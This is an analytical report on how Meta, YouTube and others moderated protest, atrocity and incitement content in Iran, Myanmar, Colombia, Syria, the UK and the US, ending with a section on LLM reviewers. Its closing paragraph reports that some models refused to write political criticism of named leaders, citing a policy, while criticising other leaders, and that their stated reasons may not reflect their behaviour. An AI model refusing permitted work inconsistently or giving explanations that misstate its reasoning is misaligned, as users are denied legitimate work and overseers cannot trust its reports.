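Biddle (2026) reports in *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* that the United States and Israel then killed Khamenei on the first day of their war against Iran. An exception for Khamenei's name does little for people protesting against his successor. Unless Meta has changed its guidance, "marg bar" followed by a new leader's name would again meet the criteria for removal.

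### Videos from a hospital and a morgue

In February 2026, two Instagram users posted footage to document the killings of the previous month, and Meta removed both posts. The first post, by a self-described professional journalist, was a video from a Tehran hospital on 8 January, the day the authorities began cutting off the internet. It showed badly injured and apparently dead people, and its caption warned viewers about the contents and said that these deaths could not be dismissed as accidents. The second post showed similar footage from morgues in Mashhad, dated 9 January, and was meant for people searching for relatives' bodies.

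The Oversight Board published its summary decision on 1 September 2026. By then, Meta had admitted both errors and restored the videos for adults only, behind a warning screen. Meta said that the captions showed the users wanted to raise awareness, and that the bodies were in bags in a medical setting. The setting matters because Meta's ban on videos of exposed organs applies only outside medical settings.

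These were therefore fairly easy cases under Meta's own rule. The medical exception would not have covered a video of the same injuries filmed in the street, where security forces were shooting people. Meta could have kept that video up only for the first reason, and it still removes such footage by default unless a specialist team looks at the context.

The decision does not disclose whether software or a person made the original removals. Either is plausible, since a classifier could have flagged the images or a reviewer could have overlooked the body bags or the captions. The two cases are good evidence that Meta wrongly removed documentation of the killings, but they can't show that automation was responsible.

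Restoring videos on appeal does not help when nobody appeals. In an earlier case about Armenian prisoners of war, the Board recommended that Meta preserve evidence of atrocities, share it with the competent authorities where appropriate, and publish its procedure for doing so. Meta briefed the Board on a new approach to keeping such material but published nothing to demonstrate it. People whose footage Meta has deleted therefore cannot tell from public documents whether a copy still exists for a court to use.

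### Posts that support the government

Internal records seen by Biddle show that during the war, Israel asked Meta to take down posts that mourned Khamenei, supported Iran's retaliatory attacks or showed the impact of Iranian missiles. Meta complied in some cases, though its grounds are unclear from the records. In some requests, Israel cited only Meta's rules and did not claim that the post was illegal in Israel.

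Those rules give such requests a good chance of success. Iran's Revolutionary Guard is on Meta's list of banned organisations, so praising its missile launches can break the rules, but there is no equivalent ban on praising American or Israeli air strikes. Meta replied that anybody can report a post and that it applies the same policies regardless of who complains. It may do so in each decision, but the policies treat the two sides' armed forces differently.

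Meta did not tell Biddle how many of the requests it had granted. Years earlier, the Oversight Board had asked Meta to publish the number of government requests based on Meta's own rules. Meta declared that recommendation complete in the second half of 2025, pointing mainly to its reports for the European Union and Turkey, which do not count requests from Israel.

Opponents of the Iranian government have complained that Meta leaves too much of the government's propaganda online. In June 2025 an Instagram account posted a picture of a man in military-style clothing, with text saying that the unity of Iran's people was making "your bodies tremble" and that "we" had been sleeping in combat gear, waiting for "you". The post got more than 140,000 views before the account was disabled. In early January 2026, as the killing of protesters peaked, another account posted a video of what appeared to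 be security forces riding through a city on motorcycles. The caption promised to sacrifice everything for the regime, and the hashtags included #Protest and #Unrest. The video got about 6,000 views.

Several users reported the two posts, but Meta left them up. A user then told the Oversight Board that the posts were part of a coordinated attempt to intimidate dissidents. The Board noted that both accounts were less than two months old when they posted, and that both usernames contained a code associated with a pro-Iranian hacking group. It said the posts "could be" part of an influence operation (a campaign by people who hide who they are or whom they work for), but it did not say that the Iranian state ran the accounts.

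It is unclear from the words alone whether Meta was wrong. In *Iranian content at centre of potential inquiry by Meta Oversight Board*, Combs described the first post as a call for calm and patience while the United States was bombing Iran. "You" could mean foreign attackers or Iranian dissidents. The motorcycle video is harder to read as harmless, given what the security forces were doing that week, but it contains no explicit threat.

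Meta's *Pro-Iranian Government Posts* (2026) justifies leaving the posts up only on the ground that they did not break its misinformation policy. This hardly answers the users' complaint, because they were worried about intimidation and about who was behind the accounts, and a vow to die for the regime is neither true nor false. YouTube, by contrast, suspended a pro-Iran account in April 2026 for breaking its policies on deception. The account had shared videos in the style of *The Lego Movie*.

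When the Board announced the two cases on 30 June 2026, it asked the public how platforms should detect influence operations. It had noticed signals in the accounts, which a classifier or reviewer who saw only the posts would have missed. But a platform that treated new accounts as suspicious would also flag Iranian dissidents who had just opened accounts to hide from the police.

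## What does Myanmar show about removing too little and too much?

Before and during the army's attacks on the Rohingya in 2017, Facebook left up calls to kill members of this Muslim minority, partly because it employed hardly anyone who could read Burmese. It later hired reviewers and extended its software, but it still missed much of the hate speech and also removed a widely shared post against the 2021 military coup. The evidence that Facebook removed too little is much better than the evidence that it removed too much, because investigators have spent years looking for hate speech in Myanmar, while nobody has counted the political posts it wrongly removed there.

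### Calls to kill that stayed up

In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign in which they killed thousands of Rohingya and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission told the UN Human Rights Council in 2018 that social media had played a "significant" role, in a country where Facebook was the internet for most users. The mission called Facebook's response slow and ineffective. It did not measure how far social media posts had led to violence and asked for an independent study of that question. Facebook could not give the mission any figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

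Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) reproduces the mission's account of its own attempt to use Facebook's reporting system. A post called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for allegedly cooperating with the mission, and commenters urged people to find and kill him. The mission reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that it broke no rule. Facebook removed it several weeks later, after the mission got help from a contact at the company. Months after that, the mission found at least 16 copies still online.

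Reports from ordinary users were no more effective. A Rohingya teacher told Amnesty International that he had reported hateful posts more than 100 times since 2014 without any result. In June 2017 Facebook staff assured Victoire Rio, who worked for a technology hub in Myanmar, that a review took six hours on average. Rio and her colleagues tested this and found that most reviews took more than 48 hours. Many answers came within minutes of the 48-hour mark, which she took to be an internal target.

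### One reviewer in Dublin

In *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), Reuters reported that Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014, a contractor in Dublin, and that a second started in early 2015. The reviewers in Manila who handled posts from Myanmar spoke English but no Burmese, and one person who worked there recalled that they would say they didn't know the language.

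Accounts differ on how many Burmese speakers were moderating Facebook in 2018. A book cited by Amnesty International counted five in April, for 18 million users in Myanmar. Facebook told US senators in June that it had added dozens over two years, and Reuters' sources said a team at an outsourced office in Kuala Lumpur had about 60 people. The count of five may leave out contractors, but either way, most of the hiring came too late to help the Rohingya.

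Software could not fill the gap. Over 90% of phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, according to Facebook's *Update on Myanmar* (2018). This font system stores Burmese text differently from Unicode, the international standard, so the same word can reach a classifier as two different strings of characters, and a model trained on one may not recognise the other. The update also acknowledged that people using Zawgyi could not properly read help pages written in Unicode.

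A Facebook official admitted to Reuters that the company's systems had trouble identifying slurs in Burmese, and its translation tool was worse. One post from August 2017 began "Kill all the kalars that you see in Myanmar", using a slur for Muslims and people of South Asian descent. The tool translated this into English as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." A reviewer in Manila who relied on that translation would have had no reason to remove the post.

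### What the ranking system added

Facebook's ranking software also influenced how many people saw hateful posts, because it favoured posts that drew reactions, comments and shares. After riots in Mandalay in 2014, Facebook released stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which users could post under hateful content. Activists noticed that the software counted each sticker as a sign of interest and showed the post to more people.

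Facebook's Instant Articles programme, which reached Myanmar in 2016, also gave publishers a share of advertising revenue that depended on clicks and views. In 2015, six of the ten websites in Myanmar with the most engagement on Facebook were legitimate news media. By 2018 none were, and Rio found that clickbait sites had replaced them. Many of these sites had spread stories about the Rohingya, such as claims that Muslims were hiding weapons in mosques, and some of their owners seemed to care only about the money.

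Amnesty International concluded that Meta "substantially contributed" to the abuses. Amnesty has good evidence that Facebook's design rewarded this kind of content, but the size of the effect in 2017 is uncertain. Its most striking document dates from 2020, when Meta investigated a video by Wirathu, an anti-Rohingya monk it had banned two years earlier. More than 70% of the views came from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays a suggested video after the one the user chose. The UN mission had no information about how the algorithms worked, and Meta refused to answer Amnesty's questions about the years before 2017 because of pending lawsuits.

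### The correction and its errors

Facebook banned the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, the army's television network and dozens of other pages and accounts in August 2018, on the day the UN mission reported. Almost 12 million people followed them, according to CyberScoop. In the third quarter of 2018, the company acted on about 64,000 items in Myanmar for hate speech. Facebook (2018) said it had found 63% of these before any user reported them, up from 13% at the end of 2017.

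The increase suggests that the software had improved at finding Burmese hate speech, but the figure does not show how much it still missed or how many of the removals were correct. Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn't easy* quotes Rio as seeing "a visible increase in moderation errors" in the same quarter. She said reviewers in Ireland tended to come from the diaspora and often had not lived in Myanmar since the internet became widespread there. The increase in errors is one expert's impression, though she was well placed to notice it.

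Rohingya activists were already complaining in 2017 that Facebook was censoring their posts, according to Quartz's *In Myanmar, Facebook has now turned into a beast, UN investigators say*. If they were right, people trying to document the attacks lost posts while calls for more attacks stayed up.

Facebook also began using AI to demote violent and dehumanising comments and posts with graphic violence until a reviewer had looked at them. This could slow the spread of incitement without deleting anything, but it could also hide a video of soldiers burning a village when people most needed to see it.

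### A sentence about Muslims

On 29 October 2020, a user posted two photographs of a drowned Syrian toddler in a Burmese-language group for intellectual discussion. The user asked why Muslims had reacted so little to China's treatment of the Uyghurs, when cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad had led to killings in France. The user also wrote that the events in France had reduced their sympathy for the child, and seemed to imply that he might have grown up to be an extremist.

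Facebook removed a post under its rule against calling a religious group mentally deficient, because it translated one sentence as a claim that something was wrong with Muslims "psychologically". The Oversight Board's translators read the sentence as "Those male Muslims have something wrong in their mindset." In its January 2021 decision, *Myanmar post about Muslims*, the Board ordered Facebook to restore the post because it saw the text as a comment on inconsistent reactions, not an attack. The Board's experts said hatred of Muslims in Myanmar was common and sometimes severe, but claims of mental illness were not a significant part of it.

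Muslim Advocates' *Facebook Oversight Board 'Bent Over Backwards' to Protect Anti-Muslim Hate* (2021) called the distinction absurd. The objection has some force, since even the Board's translation generalises about how Muslim men think, and the remark about the child makes the post harder to defend. The Board called Facebook's caution understandable, with an election days away and a recent history of mass killing. The case is therefore weaker evidence of over-removal than it would seem from the Board's decision to overturn Facebook. It also shows how much can depend on the translation of a single word. The Board did not disclose whether software or a person removed the post.

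### A swear word and a coup

In the second, clearer case, from April 2021, a Facebook user who appeared to be in Myanmar proposed ways to cut off the army's funding, two months after it seized power. One idea was to give tax revenue to a committee of legislators who opposed the coup. About 500,000 people saw the post and about 6,000 shared it.

The post mentioned that people in Hong Kong had moved their banking to the UK to get it out of China's reach. In that passage, the user wrote "$တရုတ်", pronounced "sout ta-yote". The dollar sign stands for a swear word, and "ta-yote" can mean either China or the Chinese people. Facebook translated the phrase as "fucking Chinese" and removed the post as hate speech. Its rule banned swearing at people because of their nationality but allowed attacks on countries. According to the Oversight Board's *Myanmar bot*, two translators had no doubt that the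 word referred to the state, since the passage was about Chinese government policy.

No user had reported the post, although its author suspected that the army's informants had. Facebook's software had picked a shared copy for a sample of posts used to train a classifier. A human reviewer labelled the copy as hate speech, and Facebook deleted it. An internal account called the "administrative action bot" then found the original and sent it for review. Two more reviewers judged it to be hate speech, and a fourth rejected the author's appeal. All four reviewers belonged to Facebook's Burmese team.

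So software selected the post, but reviewers who knew the language misread it. An unpublished Facebook instruction had pushed them towards removal by treating the phrase as an attack on both the people and the state unless the user made clear that it meant only the state. The Oversight Board thought the user had made this clear, which would make the removal wrong even under that instruction. It also recommended that Facebook provide its internal guidance in the languages its reviewers work in.

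Facebook had reason to be careful. It cited reports that anti-Chinese feeling was rising after the coup and that a suspected arson at a factory in Yangon had killed, hurt or trapped several Chinese people. But the default was badly suited to a language that uses one word for a country and its people, and it would repeatedly affect critics of China's role in Myanmar.

The mistake could also spread through the training data. Facebook had used the post as an example of hate speech, so a classifier could learn to give similar criticism of China a high score. The Board told Facebook to relabel the post as harmless, but that corrects only one example. There could be many like it, because Facebook had sampled this post automatically and the same instruction applied to every reviewer.

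### Why a different threshold would not have helped

Suppose a classifier gives a call to kill Muslims a score of 0.2, because it cannot read the font, and gives a post swearing at the Chinese government 0.9, because reviewers mislabelled similar posts. If the platform removes posts that score above 0.8, it takes down the political post and leaves the call to kill online. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would leave both online, and lowering it to 0.1 would remove both, along with every harmless post that scores above 0.1.

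No threshold gets both posts right, however a company weighs the two kinds of error, because their scores are in the wrong order. Correcting the order requires accurate labels, guidance that fits the language, and software that can read both fonts. Hiring Burmese speakers was necessary, but the four reviewers in the coup case show that it was not enough.

### Banning the army, losing the evidence

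After the coup, Facebook first reduced the reach of the army's pages, then banned the army altogether in late February 2021. A month later its software was still recommending pages that supported the army and broke Facebook's rules on violence and misinformation, according to Global Witness' *Myanmar’s military massacred civilians. Facebook’s algorithm amplified pro-military misleading and violent content*. In March 2022 Global Witness submitted eight advertisements in Burmese containing hate speech that the UN mission had quoted in its reports, and Facebook approved all eight. Eight advertisements are too few to estimate an error rate, but they contained published examples of what Facebook had promised to catch.

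Much less is known about what happened to posts by the coup's opponents. When the Oversight Board took up the "ta-yote" case, it invited the public to describe wrongful removals of political speech. It received ten comments, which yielded no estimate of the number of removals.

Banning the generals also took their statements out of public view. The UN mission's 444-page report mentions Facebook 289 times, mostly as the source of posts by soldiers, officials and other public figures, according to Asia Times. BSR, which assessed Facebook's impact in Myanmar in 2018, advised the company to preserve such material and share it with investigators.

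The Gambia, which brought a genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in 2019, asked a US court to make Facebook hand over deleted posts and account records. Facebook argued that the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, prohibited this. In September 2021 a magistrate judge ordered the company to disclose the material, ruling that the law did not protect posts Facebook had itself taken down. A district judge reversed that order in December. Facebook's argument had some merit, because the same law stops it from giving a dissident's messages to a military government. But the reversal left The Gambia without a way to compel access to the posts for its genocide case.

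UN investigators have had more success. In March 2024 they reported that 43 Facebook pages had posted over 10,000 hateful messages between July and December 2017, and attributed the campaign to the army, according to Rohingya Vision's *IIMM announces Myanmar military’s spread of anti-Rohingya hate speech*. Facebook had removed the pages and said it was cooperating with the investigators.

### What is known about 2025 and 2026

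The best recent evidence is Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026). From August 2025 to July 2026, the organisation collected 612 posts that it judged serious enough to restrict under international law, with 232 on Facebook, 301 on Telegram and 79 on TikTok. More than half of the Facebook posts targeted the Rohingya. The researchers watched the Facebook posts for a month, used ordinary accounts inside Myanmar to report those that were still up, and appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report.

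| Stage | Posts that disappeared | Posts still up |
|---|---|---|
| First month, before any report by the researchers | 132 | 100 |
| After their reports | 3 | 97 |
| After their appeals | 13 | 84 |

The result in the first row is better than anything documented in 2017, though some of the 132 posts may have disappeared because the people who posted them deleted them. The reports had a low success rate partly because the researchers reported only sampled posts that were still up after a month. They reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the sample, so the table shows little about how Facebook handles direct calls to violence.

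Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the researchers filed them, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that software closed them at a deadline without anyone assessing them, but acknowledges that Facebook may process decisions in batches. The suspicion is reasonable because Rio saw a similar pattern at 48 hours in 2017, and Meta's software closed the appeal over the Iranian cartoon without anyone reading it.

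Some of the 84 surviving posts may not have broken Facebook's rules. Three quarters of the Facebook sample contained slurs or mockery of a group's identity, and only about 1% called for imminent physical harm. Human Rights Myanmar weighed the country's history heavily when deciding which posts to include. By that standard, it might well have included the post about Muslims that the Oversight Board restored.

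Meta's worldwide removals for violence and incitement fell from 11.5 million in the second half of 2024 to 1.4 million in the second half of 2025, after it cut back automatic enforcement. Meta still publishes no figures for Myanmar, eight years after the UN mission complained about their absence, so outsiders don't know how much of the fall happened there. They also can't tell whether Meta's LLM reviewers read Burmese better than its earlier classifiers did.

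There is even less evidence about Telegram and TikTok. Direct calls for physical harm made up 13% of the Telegram and TikTok posts in the sample, and nearly half of those posts targeted women. Human Rights Myanmar has not published results on how TikTok responded. It could not run the same test on Telegram, which does not tell users whether anyone has reviewed their reports and offers no comparable appeal. The organisation also looked only for hatred that stayed up. A similar study of Burmese political posts that platforms took down would have to start with the people who posted them, many of whom have good reason not to identify themselves while the army is looking for its critics.

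## What went wrong at protests elsewhere?

Meta deleted a Colombian cartoon about police violence because of a human reviewer's mistake, and suspended an American protest movement's account after a program read data from Instagram too quickly. Neither error began with a classifier mislabeling a post. YouTube has deleted hundreds of thousands of videos from Syria, often without making clear how far software, reviewers or its rules were responsible. During a week of riots in Britain, Meta wrongly left up a call to burn buildings.

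### A cartoon that stayed banned after 210 successful appeals

In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon as a comment on someone else's post. It imitated the National Police crest and showed three officers beating a person who lay bleeding on the ground beside a book and a pencil. The text included the words "Bolillo y Pata" ("baton and kick"). The comment broke none of Meta's rules, but Meta's software deleted it in January 2022, 16 months after it was posted.

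According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer mistakenly put the cartoon in a matching bank for criminal organisations. Meta can set a bank to scan old posts as well as new uploads, which is presumably how the software found a comment with three views and no user reports.

Two reviewers are supposed to agree before an image goes into this kind of bank. Meta mentioned only one in its explanation, so it is unclear whether a second reviewer made the same mistake or the safeguard failed in some other way.

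Meta was even worse at removing the image from the bank. After the software deleted copies of the cartoon, 215 users appealed, and reviewers agreed with 210 of them. But a successful appeal did not remove the image from the bank, so the software could go on deleting other copies. Meta had an alarm for banked images with many successful appeals, and it alerted an engineering team at around the time the user's comment came down. A month later, the image was still in the bank, and the Board could not establish whether the engineers had told anyone who could review it.

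The user who went to the Board had first appealed to Meta and lost. Meta dropped the finding about criminal organisations but decided instead that the cartoon broke the rule on violence and incitement. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong. After the Board took the case, Meta restored the comment and the remaining copies, and cancelled the strikes.

Meta told the Board how many copies the software had removed but barred the Board from publishing the number, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. The 215 appeals allow only a rough guess. In the EU in early 2025, Facebook users appealed about one in six removals under the banned-organisations rule. At that rate, 215 appeals would mean about 1,300 removals, but Colombians in 2022 may have appealed much more or less often.

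Meta said in its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, that it expected more of its image banks to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on an image after a small number of successful appeals so that someone can review it again. For some established banks, Meta already picked out images with high appeal rates within 48 hours for a possible second review. The circuit breaker is better than the old alarm because it stops the deletions even if nobody reads the alert.

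Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that figures for one part of the system could mislead people because a later step may correct an earlier mistake. That argument is reasonable for a single post, but it doesn't fit this case well, because appeals reversed 210 removals without fixing what caused them.

### Syria's missing videos

Syrian activists began publishing their own footage on YouTube during the 2011 uprising. Some recalled that media channels had refused to show it. In August 2017, YouTube announced that it was using machine learning to find violent extremist videos. Hundreds of thousands of videos from the Syrian conflict then disappeared without notice, according to The New Arab.

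Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Syrian Archive and Witness, blamed automated flagging for the loss of thousands of Syrian channels, some of which had documented protests and others of which had reported on attacks. By May 2019, at least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations had become unavailable, including 381 of airstrikes on hospitals and other medical facilities.

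The Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence of crimes by all sides in the war, can count these losses because it keeps its own copies. Each month it runs a script that checks whether the original posts are still online, according to the Taipei Times (2020). Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020) reports that in June 2020, 361,061 of the 1,748,358 archived YouTube videos, or 21%, were no longer available. By March 2021 the share was almost a quarter, according to an AFP article in Rudaw, *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021).

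These counts include videos that users took down themselves, so they overstate how many YouTube had removed at the time. About 12% of the tweets in the same archive had also disappeared, for a similar mixture of reasons. But the YouTube counts also leave out videos that YouTube deleted and later restored. AFP reported that the Syrian Archive had helped to restore more than 650,000 videos since 2017. An undated profile of the group, Framer Framed's *Syrian Archive*, gives 350,357, which may be an earlier total.

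The role of software is harder to establish. Automated systems flagged 93% of the videos YouTube removed worldwide in the first quarter of 2020. But YouTube said that until that March, people reviewed any video flagged as violent extremism before the company took it down. If that is true, human reviewers approved many of the earlier removals. When the pandemic reduced its office staff, YouTube let software remove some videos without human review. The Syrian Archive reported that the takedown rate had "roughly doubled" since the beginning of 2020, from 13% to 20%, although that is an increase of about half. The timing is consistent with software causing the increase, and YouTube acknowledged that relying more on software meant removing more videos that might not break its rules.

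In other cases the rules themselves may have required the removal. Al-Mutez Billah, a young Syrian citizen-journalist, posted videos of air strikes and jihadist takeovers on his YouTube page. Islamic State executed him for this work when he was 21. YouTube's software deleted the page in 2017, three years after his death. AFP reported that the footage violated YouTube's standards and that nobody could have the page restored because he was dead. If the rule was the problem, better software would not have saved the videos. YouTube told AFP that it acts quickly when someone points out a mistaken removal, but Human Rights Watch knew of at least one case in which YouTube took two years to restore content.

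Investigators have already used this kind of footage in court. In 2017, a Swedish court sentenced a Syrian rebel to life in prison after investigators found him in a video of the killing of seven captured soldiers. The same year, the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander based largely on social media videos. The ICC cannot use search warrants to obtain deleted posts from platforms, and it often starts investigating years after the crime. Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 social media links in its own reports and found that 619 (11%) no longer worked. In most cases, it did not know who had removed the content.

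Human Rights Watch accepted that platforms should quickly remove posts that could incite violence, but wanted platforms to preserve possible evidence of serious crimes and work with an independent organisation that would store it. Its model was the American system for images of child sexual exploitation, in which platforms must keep what they remove for 90 days and send a copy to a national centre. Evidence of war crimes would be harder to handle this way, since someone would have to decide which of millions of violent videos might matter to a court and who should be allowed to see the victims in them.

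Five years later, an archiving duty was still only a proposal in the EU. Gribanova (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Platform Control Over Historical Memory*, suggested adding one to the Digital Services Act. Platforms would place deleted evidence in secure storage, where international courts, UN investigators and some national prosecutors could use it. A government that had requested the deletion could not access it.

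For now, private archives do much of the preservation work. In 2024 French authorities used material held by Mnemonic, the Syrian Archive's parent organisation, to obtain an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad over chemical attacks, according to SBS's *Saving history*. YouTube has continued to delete human rights footage. On 3 October 2025 it removed the channel of the Palestinian rights organisation Al-Haq, and Dawn reported that hundreds of videos disappeared in the removals. A lawyer at the Centre for Constitutional Rights accused YouTube of furthering the Trump administration's agenda. If that is true, YouTube removed the channel deliberately rather than through a software error.

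### Ninety minutes on 17 October 2026

The No Kings coalition held a national day of action on 17 October 2026 and used it to encourage early voting. Its main Instagram account disappeared at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, when events were at their height. Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that the account was offline for about 90 minutes. Even after the public could see it again, the organisers could not get into it for several hours.

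That day Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he gave a different explanation, saying that Meta's security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts. It read at roughly four times normal human speed, according to The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026). Stone said the requests resembled "automated bot traffic" and that Meta's protections had wrongly taken the account offline, as quoted in Torff's *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026). He also apologised.

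The two explanations describe quite different behaviour. The first resembles the 2020 case in which a spam filter blocked Black Lives Matter posts. The second, about how fast a program was reading, is more specific. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) attributes it to a finding by Instagram's engineers, but it still depends on Meta's account of its own systems.

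If the second explanation is right, the software correctly detected automated activity, but Meta was wrong to respond by suspending the account. Meta could have slowed or blocked the tool's requests while leaving the account visible to protesters. A better content classifier or an LLM reviewer would not have helped, because under either explanation, Meta did not suspend the account for the content of its posts.

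Meta's changing explanation gave people reason to be suspicious, but neither version is evidence that anyone at the company wanted to silence the movement. The coalition also said it had received reports that posts about No Kings and early voting were inaccessible or restricted across Meta's platforms. The burst of reading might explain the suspension of one account, but it would not explain a wider restriction on other people's posts, so Meta's apology leaves those complaints unanswered.

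Three days later, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board asked why the coalition's accounts had no Cross-check protection and why Meta's election work had not led to a much quicker correction. They listed the suspension among "recurring enforcement failures", along with restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president. His complaints about Meta had already led to court orders.

The co-chairs had good reason to ask about cross-check, since the day of action was a planned national event just before an election. But cross-check, which protects listed accounts from mistaken content decisions, would have helped only if it also applied to Meta's security systems. Otherwise, those systems could still suspend a listed account. The co-chairs also complained that Meta publishes counts of stored ads and removed accounts but no measure of how well its election protections work. A count of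 removed accounts would not distinguish No Kings from a network of bots.

### Calls to riot that stayed up

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance workshop in Southport, in northern England. People online falsely claimed that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker and shared one such post more than six million times. Riots began on 30 July and continued until 7 August. Crowds attacked the police, mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers.

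The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) concerns three Facebook posts from that period:

- On 31 July, a user called on people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where "migrants", "terrorists" and "scum" lived. The day before, a group had thrown bricks and petrol bombs at a mosque.
- Also on 31 July, a user reposted a picture of four Muslim men chasing a crying toddler past the Houses of Parliament. One of the men held a knife.
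- On 4 August, a user reposted a picture of a giant white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing several Muslim men. It gave a time and place to gather in Newcastle on 10 August, and the caption was "Here we go again".

Other users reported all three posts. Meta's software found no violation and upheld its decisions when the users appealed. Nobody at Meta looked at the posts until the Board selected the cases, which Meta announced in December.

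Human review then corrected only one of the three decisions. Meta removed the call to smash mosques, which was so explicit that the software's failure to catch it is hard to excuse. But Meta's experts still thought both pictures, which were probably AI-generated, followed the rules. The Board partly blamed the guidance for reviewers, which Meta had written mainly for text and which staff seemed to use as a checklist. A reviewer checking for a written threat and a named target would find neither in the picture of the giant man.

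Meta defended that picture by arguing that it invited people to a gathering without threatening anyone, and that company policy protects political speech around protests. This would usually be a good argument, since many ordinary protest posters combine an angry image with a time and place. But rioters had already attacked a hotel for asylum seekers and burned a library, and people had used the same hashtag, "EnoughIsEnough", to organise earlier riots, so the Board was right to read "Here we go again" as a call for more violence. As with the Iranian slogan against Khamenei, a reviewer needed local knowledge to see this.

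The picture with the knife is a less clear case of incitement. Meta interpreted it as a reference to the Muslim man or men wrongly accused of the Southport killings. The Board replied that the picture showed four attackers and a single toddler in London, with a plane flying towards Big Ben, and that it portrayed Muslims in general as terrorists. The Board's reading is more convincing, but the picture contained no call to action. The Board found that it broke the rule on hateful conduct, not the rule on threats.

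Meta was also slow to use its emergency measures. It designated the United Kingdom a high-risk location on 6 August, one day before the riots ended. The designation let it remove calls to bring weapons anywhere in the country or to force entry into high-risk places. The Board recommended conditions that would immediately activate Meta's Crisis Policy Protocol. Meta agreed only to assess this in its response, *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025), because it wanted to balance speed with a consistent approach. A faster trigger would have helped in Britain, but it could also bring emergency restrictions to protests that turn out to be peaceful.

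The Board also wanted in-house reviewers to examine posts that could lead to imminent violence and to send guidance to the much larger group of ordinary reviewers. Meta replied that it already had such a procedure and had used it during the protests in Turkey in March 2025. Meta updated the procedure in the summer of 2024, when software alone cleared the call to smash mosques.

Three posts are too few to show how much incitement Meta missed. The company said it had removed thousands of posts, according to Nation.Cymru's *Oversight Board overturns Facebook decision to leave up posts about summer riots* (2025). It had also, within hours, labelled and demoted several posts that gave a false name for the killer. The Board argued that during the riots even a user with little influence could write something that spread quickly and did great harm, so it did not need to show that any of the three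 posts had caused an attack.

### How long did the errors last?

| Case | Protest or unrest | Duration of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Colombian cartoon | Protests in September 2020 | About a month for this user, starting in January 2022 |
| Syrian videos | Uprising from 2011, then years of war | Varied widely; permanent for at least one channel |
| No Kings account | One day of action | About 90 minutes offline, and several hours without access for organisers |
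| British call to smash mosques | Nine days of riots | About four months |
| British pictures | Nine days of riots | Almost nine months |

Meta's error over No Kings was by far the shortest, but the protest was short too. If the main events lasted eight hours, the account was missing for almost a fifth of that time, when the protest was busiest. The organisers' longer loss of access may have mattered more, because they could not use the account to tell people about route changes or dangers.

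The call to smash mosques stayed online more than ten times as long as the riots lasted. Most of the danger was in the first week, so removing the call months later did little to protect the people it threatened. The invitation to gather in Newcastle was still on Facebook more than eight months after the date it advertised.

In Colombia, the software removed the cartoon long after the protest that inspired it. The month's delay probably did this user little harm, since only three people had seen the comment, but the same mistake affected everyone else who had posted the image. Late restoration is most useful for the Syrian footage because investigators may not need a video until years after the crime, though YouTube or an archive must still have a copy when they do.

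## Do large language models judge dissent better than earlier classifiers?

Large language models can use context that earlier classifiers ignored, which should help with many of the slogans and news reports that platforms have wrongly removed. How much it helps in practice is uncertain. Meta reports that its models make fewer mistakes than human reviewers, but it hasn't said how they perform on protest posts. The independent studies described below mostly test models on hate speech or examine the models' own political writing.

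### Two verdicts on a cardboard coffin

In an invented example, people are marching against a rise in bread prices. A user posts a photo of a cardboard coffin with the caption "Tonight we bury the minister. Ministry gate, 8 p.m. Bring candles and a drum." The platform has this rule: "Remove threats to kill a person and calls for others to do so. Allow figurative statements unless there are signs that someone may act on them."

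An earlier classifier does not take the rule as input. Because real threats often combine a target, a time, a place and a word about death, it gives the caption a high score, and the platform removes the post.

An LLM reviewer is given the rule along with the post, but it can still make the same mistake. It might remove a post because the text names a target, a time and a place, and threatens to bury the target. That verdict sounds reasonable, but it doesn't apply the whole rule. A reviewer that applied all of it would leave the post up, because the cardboard coffin and the request to bring candles and a drum show that this is a mock funeral, and there is no sign of a planned attack.

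If gunmen had shot at the minister that morning, the caption might be a threat, or the organisers might have planned the mock funeral a week earlier. A model is unlikely to be able to tell which unless the platform gives it the day's news.

If mock funerals spread to other cities, the platform can amend the rule to allow them unless the post mentions a weapon or a home address. The model can apply the amended rule the same day, whereas engineers would normally have to collect new examples and retrain a classifier. Bad rules take effect just as quickly. An LLM reviewer that followed Meta's old instruction on "death to" statements about heads of state would have removed the cartoon of Khamenei, as the human reviewer did.

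The model can also give the user a reason. If the reason is the time and place, the user can point to the coffin and the drum in reply, which is harder with a score of 0.91. But the stated reason may not be what caused the verdict. When the Oversight Board asked models to write political criticism, some refused, citing a general policy against criticising named world leaders, then criticised other leaders by name. The Board warned that a model's explanations are not a reliable account of its behaviour.

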